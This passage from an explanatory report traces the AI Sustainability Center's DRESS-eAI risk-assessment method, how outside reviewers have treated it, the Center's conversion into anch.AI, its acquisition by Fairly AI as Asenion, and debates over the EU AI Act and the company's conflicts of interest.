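
The claim of input therefore more likely refers to the assessment list, though the Center had a first version of its framework by January 2019 and could have submitted it for the guidelines. Either way, giving input wouldn't show that the Center had any influence, since an expert group can receive a document and ignore it. Felländer and colleagues cite the assessment list as an existing proposal for self-assessment and don't claim to have contributed to it.

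### What outside reviewers have found

No independent test of DRESS-eAI seems to have been published. In an overview of methods, Irigoyen and colleagues briefly describe it as a practical approach that combines technical, legal and social views, but they didn't test it. They also find that approaches to AI risk assessment often haven't been thoroughly tested across different kinds of organisation.

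The method's absence from other reviews isn't evidence against it, because they were unlikely to cover it. Xia and colleagues compared 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations but excluded academic papers. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), in *Ethics-based AI auditing*, considered only studies published before March 2022, five months before the journal version of the method came out.

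The method's weaknesses are common. Xia and colleagues say it is unclear how well such frameworks assess or reduce risk. McCormack and Bendechache (2024) found in *Ethical AI Governance* that evaluation of trustworthy AI depends mainly on self-assessment, that questionnaires are time-consuming, and that criteria differ even between similar methods in similar industries.

Self-assessment can have stronger checks than DRESS-eAI does. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a questionnaire that Canadian federal agencies have had to complete since 2019 before they automate decisions about people. It has 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, fewer than the Center's risk scan has. But the government publishes the results, and the systems with the highest risk scores must go through external peer review.

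## How did the Center become anch.AI and then part of Asenion?

In 2021 the AI Sustainability Center turned from research and consulting to software. It took the name anch.AI, raised money from investors and sold its method as an online platform. Fairly AI bought it, probably in the spring of 2025.

### From think tank to start-up

The Center began in 2018 as what AI Magazine's *anch.AI* calls a "research and consulting think tank". In 2021 it started developing a risk assessment platform for businesses, perhaps partly because its main Vinnova grant ran out in May of that year. It still had its old name in August, when Epicenter profiled it.

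By 28 January 2022 the Center had become anch.AI. That day FinSMEs (2022) reported that the company had raised $2.1 million in seed funding, the early money investors put into a start-up. Benhamou Global Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round, and Terrain Invest, Magnus Rausing, Kent Janér and Fredrik Andersson also invested. The sum was roughly twice Vinnova's main grant.

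The company also tried to separate research from sales. According to CDO Magazine's *Former AI Sustainability Center anch.AI Secures US$2.1 Million in Seed Funding*, the Center's research team would continue in a new, independent Research Institute for Sustainable AI, led by Ricardo Vinuesa of KTH. The announcement leaves out who would pay for the institute and whether its researchers could use the company's data. The separation wasn't complete, because the main paper on DRESS-eAI, published in a journal that August, listed anch.AI as an author affiliation.

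The platform opened to the public on 22 March 2022. SiliconANGLE's *Anch.AI launches free Ethical Governance Platform* (2022) reported that any organisation could use it for free, but earlier coverage had described a subscription. Probably only the first screening was free.

anch.AI claimed more than 20 customers at the launch, but it had claimed the same number in January, so the launch can't have brought them in. The launch announcement, MarTech Series' *anch.AI Launches Ethical AI Governance Platform*, quotes two public agencies. The Swedish Tax Agency's AI strategist called the company "a trusted partner of three years", and the public employment service called it a crucial partner. Both had worked with the Center before it had software to sell. Their praise is good evidence that old partners were satisfied, but it says little about whether strangers would buy the product.

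### What the platform sold

Benhamou Global Ventures' *Anch.ai Nabs $2.1M to Accelerate Ethical AI Governance*, a copy of a VentureBeat story, gives the fullest description of how the platform worked. Together with the launch announcement, it shows that the product closely followed DRESS-eAI.

| Step | What the customer got | Closest part of DRESS-eAI |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Questions for staff about one AI system or the whole organisation | Risk scan |
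| Assessment | An estimate of which harms the system could cause and how serious they would be | Risk scenarios |
| Mitigation | A list of actions, with tools for particular risks | Choice of remedies |
| Auditing | Continuing checks, and benchmarks of how mature the organisation's practices were | Review |
| Reporting | Results for legal, business and technical staff | No separate phase |

For example, if the answers indicated a high risk of discrimination, the platform sent the user to a fairness tool. It also kept the four pitfalls and the gap analysis. Felländer's 2024 slides for a KTH research centre, *Innovation humans can trust*, link to the DRESS-eAI paper as the basis of the platform.

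The five steps did not include the phase in which an organisation asks outsiders for their views, though a customer could still talk to jobseekers or borrowers on its own initiative.

Risk assessment also changed. In DRESS-eAI, staff from different roles write the risk scenarios themselves, whereas the platform had "prediction and recommendation tools" to identify likely harms. This must have been quicker, but a lawyer and an engineer who have to agree on a scenario may each discover something the other had assumed, and they lose that chance if software writes the list. The VentureBeat story includes no figures on how often the predictions were right.

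Felländer told VentureBeat that competitors took a mainly technical perspective and missed the legal and business side. She also offered "credible third-party validation", a kind of "ethical insurance". The company's profile on the European AI site AI4Europe, *anch.AI*, likewise calls it "an independent validator". These descriptions are generous, because insurers pay when something goes wrong and a validator has to check things for itself, while most of anch.AI's information came from the customer's own staff. The 2024 slides mention "quantitative audits" as another source of data but don't explain what they measured.

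Nor did consulting disappear. A 2024 speaker's biography from Women in Tech still describes anch.AI as both a consultancy and a software platform.

### The purchase by Fairly AI

Felländer had told VentureBeat that she planned for anch.AI to be the "perceived market leader" in North America and the EU by the end of 2022. Instead, Fairly AI, a small Canadian company with a similar history, bought anch.AI. Fairly AI began in 2015 as a research project in philosophy, cognitive science and computer science and became a company in April 2020, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. BetaKit reported in 2023 that Fairly AI had raised US$1.7 million. Its chief executive, David Van Bruwaene, had studied ethics and logic and run an earlier AI start-up.

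The purchase most likely became public in spring 2025. The announcement that Benhamou Global Ventures republished has no date or price, but it appears slightly above a press release of 29 April 2025 in the list of news under the firm's *Cross-border, AI, and Enterprise 5.0*. By the last week of June, the company was using the name "Asenion (formerly Fairly AI)" to invite Canadian start-ups to an event in Toronto (Asenion, *Will You Be Able to Sell in the EU?*, 2025).

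Fairly AI, the Canadian company, was the buyer, and its chief executive stayed in charge. Some accounts still call the deal a merger, including the episode notes to CanadianSME Small Business Podcast's *Kids & AI*, an interview with Fairly AI's other founder, Fion Lee-Madan. The name Asenion, a reference to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, may have come from Fairly AI too, since the software directory entry *Asenion* lists it as a Fairly AI product. Felländer received the titles of co-founder and president of the European business.

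### What automated tests added

anch.AI asked people about AI systems, and Fairly AI had software that tested the systems. The announcement describes "test agents" for fairness, privacy and security, along with a language model for checking compliance with the EU AI Act and other rules. The directory entry also lists tools that monitor data quality, a model's performance and data drift, which means that the data a model meets in use gradually stop resembling the data it learned from.

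Automated testing addresses a weakness of the Center's method, its reliance on what staff report. A test could send a hiring model thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and count how often the model's decision changes. The result would be the same even if the staff wanted to look good.

Tests can also miss problems, because they find only what someone has told them to look for. They wouldn't reveal that nobody is accountable for a system, for example, so there is a sensible argument for combining them with a questionnaire. The announcement makes that argument but doesn't describe how the test agents work or report a case where they found something the questionnaire missed.

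It does include two sales figures. Asenion's founders say they have jointly assessed over 300 AI models for ethical and legal risks. anch.AI had earlier claimed almost 200 use cases, but a use case may involve several models, so the difference between the two figures isn't necessarily Fairly AI's share. Lee-Madan also says companies can get "up to 45%" more models into production with Asenion. The footnoted source is a study of generative AI governance by the research firm Gartner, so the figure doesn't appear to come from Asenion's own customers. It would also be an odd measure of success for an ethics tool, since stopping a harmful model would lower the number.

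More recent investment has gone into testing. In December 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) gave the company C$300,000 to commercialise its "Security for AI" tool, which checks AI systems at banks and health care companies for vulnerabilities. Public money had also helped to build the Center's questionnaire, but this grant was for security, and protecting a model against hackers does not ensure that it makes the right decisions about loans.

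### Research and sales

Becoming a company had clear advantages for the method. A questionnaire soon refers to outdated laws if nobody maintains it after a grant ends. anch.AI promised regular updates as rules changed, including assessments for human rights and EU regulation. An online tool can also reach organisations that would never join a research project.

But the company now made money from the risks it described. Before a sale, it gained if a customer was worried. When anch.AI raised its seed round, Anik Bose, a general partner at Benhamou Global Ventures, called AI risk "a sleeping giant". That may be true, but an investor in a risk assessment company would also hope it was. After a sale, the incentive reversed, because a customer who paid every year would like to hear that its risks were falling. Financial auditors have the same problem, and they work under professional rules and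 outside supervision.

Outside researchers can't study the company's database of assessments. With a few hundred assessments, they could check whether a high score for data bias predicts that a system will treat groups differently. Customers have a fair claim to confidentiality, especially when they have admitted to weaknesses, but the company could publish anonymous totals or let researchers inspect the records if they agree not to name anyone.

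Felländer argues that ethics and profit go together. In her 2024 slides, she promises chief executives a "competitive edge through client and stakeholder trust" and compliance teams that they will avoid fines under the EU AI Act. Fairly AI had likewise argued in the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Canadian Innovation* that good AI governance helps Canadian companies compete.

The trust premium depends on customers recognising careful companies, and a trustworthy validator could help them do that. But a validator's approval is informative only if companies sometimes fail to get it. The company's promotional material mentions no customer that failed to get approval.

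The company's sales argument has come to rely more on the law. Asenion told the start-ups it invited to Toronto, "If you can't prove compliance, you can't sell." That overstates the Act, which places few duties on many ordinary uses of AI. In its slides, Asenion also warns of fines of up to 7% of revenue, but that is the maximum for banned practices. The limit for most other breaches is 3%.

### Does the EU AI Act hold back innovation?

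Felländer has long argued that the AI Act need not hamper innovation. In 2022 she told readers of Norstedts Juridik that they could let the coming law become an administrative wet blanket or treat it as a chance to build trustworthy business models. In Hyperight's *Leading the Human-Centric Shift*, an undated interview from after the launch of Asenion, she says the Act "will not hamper innovation and the speed of AI adoption". She adds that, with "AI Governance support", it guides European companies towards business models that people can trust. Asenion sells that support, so her claim partly assumes that companies will buy it.

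The legal scholar Raposo (2026) takes the opposite view in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to simplify it, but Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave the EU more time.

It certainly did buy time. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates:

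- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The original date was August 2026.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Other parts are already in force, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Since August, for example, new systems that generate text or images have had to mark their output as artificial.

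Felländer and Raposo are both predicting how the high-risk rules will affect innovation, since nobody can measure the effect until companies have to follow the rules. Only Felländer has a product that depends on the answer. Lawmakers accepted that the original timetable was too hard to meet, which counts somewhat against Felländer's confidence, but a law that is difficult to introduce can still be good for business once everyone knows how to comply with it.

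The delay also gives Asenion's customers less reason to hurry, but companies still seem to expect demand. In October 2026, *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026) reported that the software company Collibra had bought a German firm that automates compliance with the Act.

### Tech giants and small models

In the Hyperight interview, Felländer says that the large technology companies have not taken responsibility for "AI pollution". Yet Microsoft and Google Sweden were among the Center's partners. Its method mostly examines organisations that use AI for a particular purpose, so her company's tools don't address most of the conduct she complains about. An employment agency, for example, can fix how it sorts jobseekers but has little influence over how a large technology company trains a model.

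Felländer proposes that Europe invest in small, open models. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so a public agency would depend less on a foreign supplier and outsiders could examine the model more easily. She says this would protect the public interest and encourage innovation "on European terms". The proposal would do less for accountability, because once thousands of organisations have copied a model, its developer can't easily see how they use it or withdraw it.

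### The Ethical AI Governance Group

In May 2026 Felländer took another post, as head of the European arm of the Ethical AI Governance Group. Venture capital investors, company executives and start-up founders formed the group, according to its press release, EAIGG (2026). Felländer announced its expansion into Europe at a conference in Stockholm. The group plans to develop practical frameworks for using AI responsibly and to run courses for board members, senior executives and policymakers.

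The group has close ties to Felländer's investor. The group's founder, Anik Bose, spoke for Benhamou Global Ventures when the firm invested in anch.AI. One of the group's new advisers, Jeff Chen, works at Combient, and Combient Mix was an early partner of anch.AI. There is nothing improper about people who know each other working together, but policymakers who take one of the courses might want to know that its organisers include people who have sold or invested in AI governance software. The release identifies Felländer as a co-founder of Asenion but doesn't mention the investment in anch.AI.
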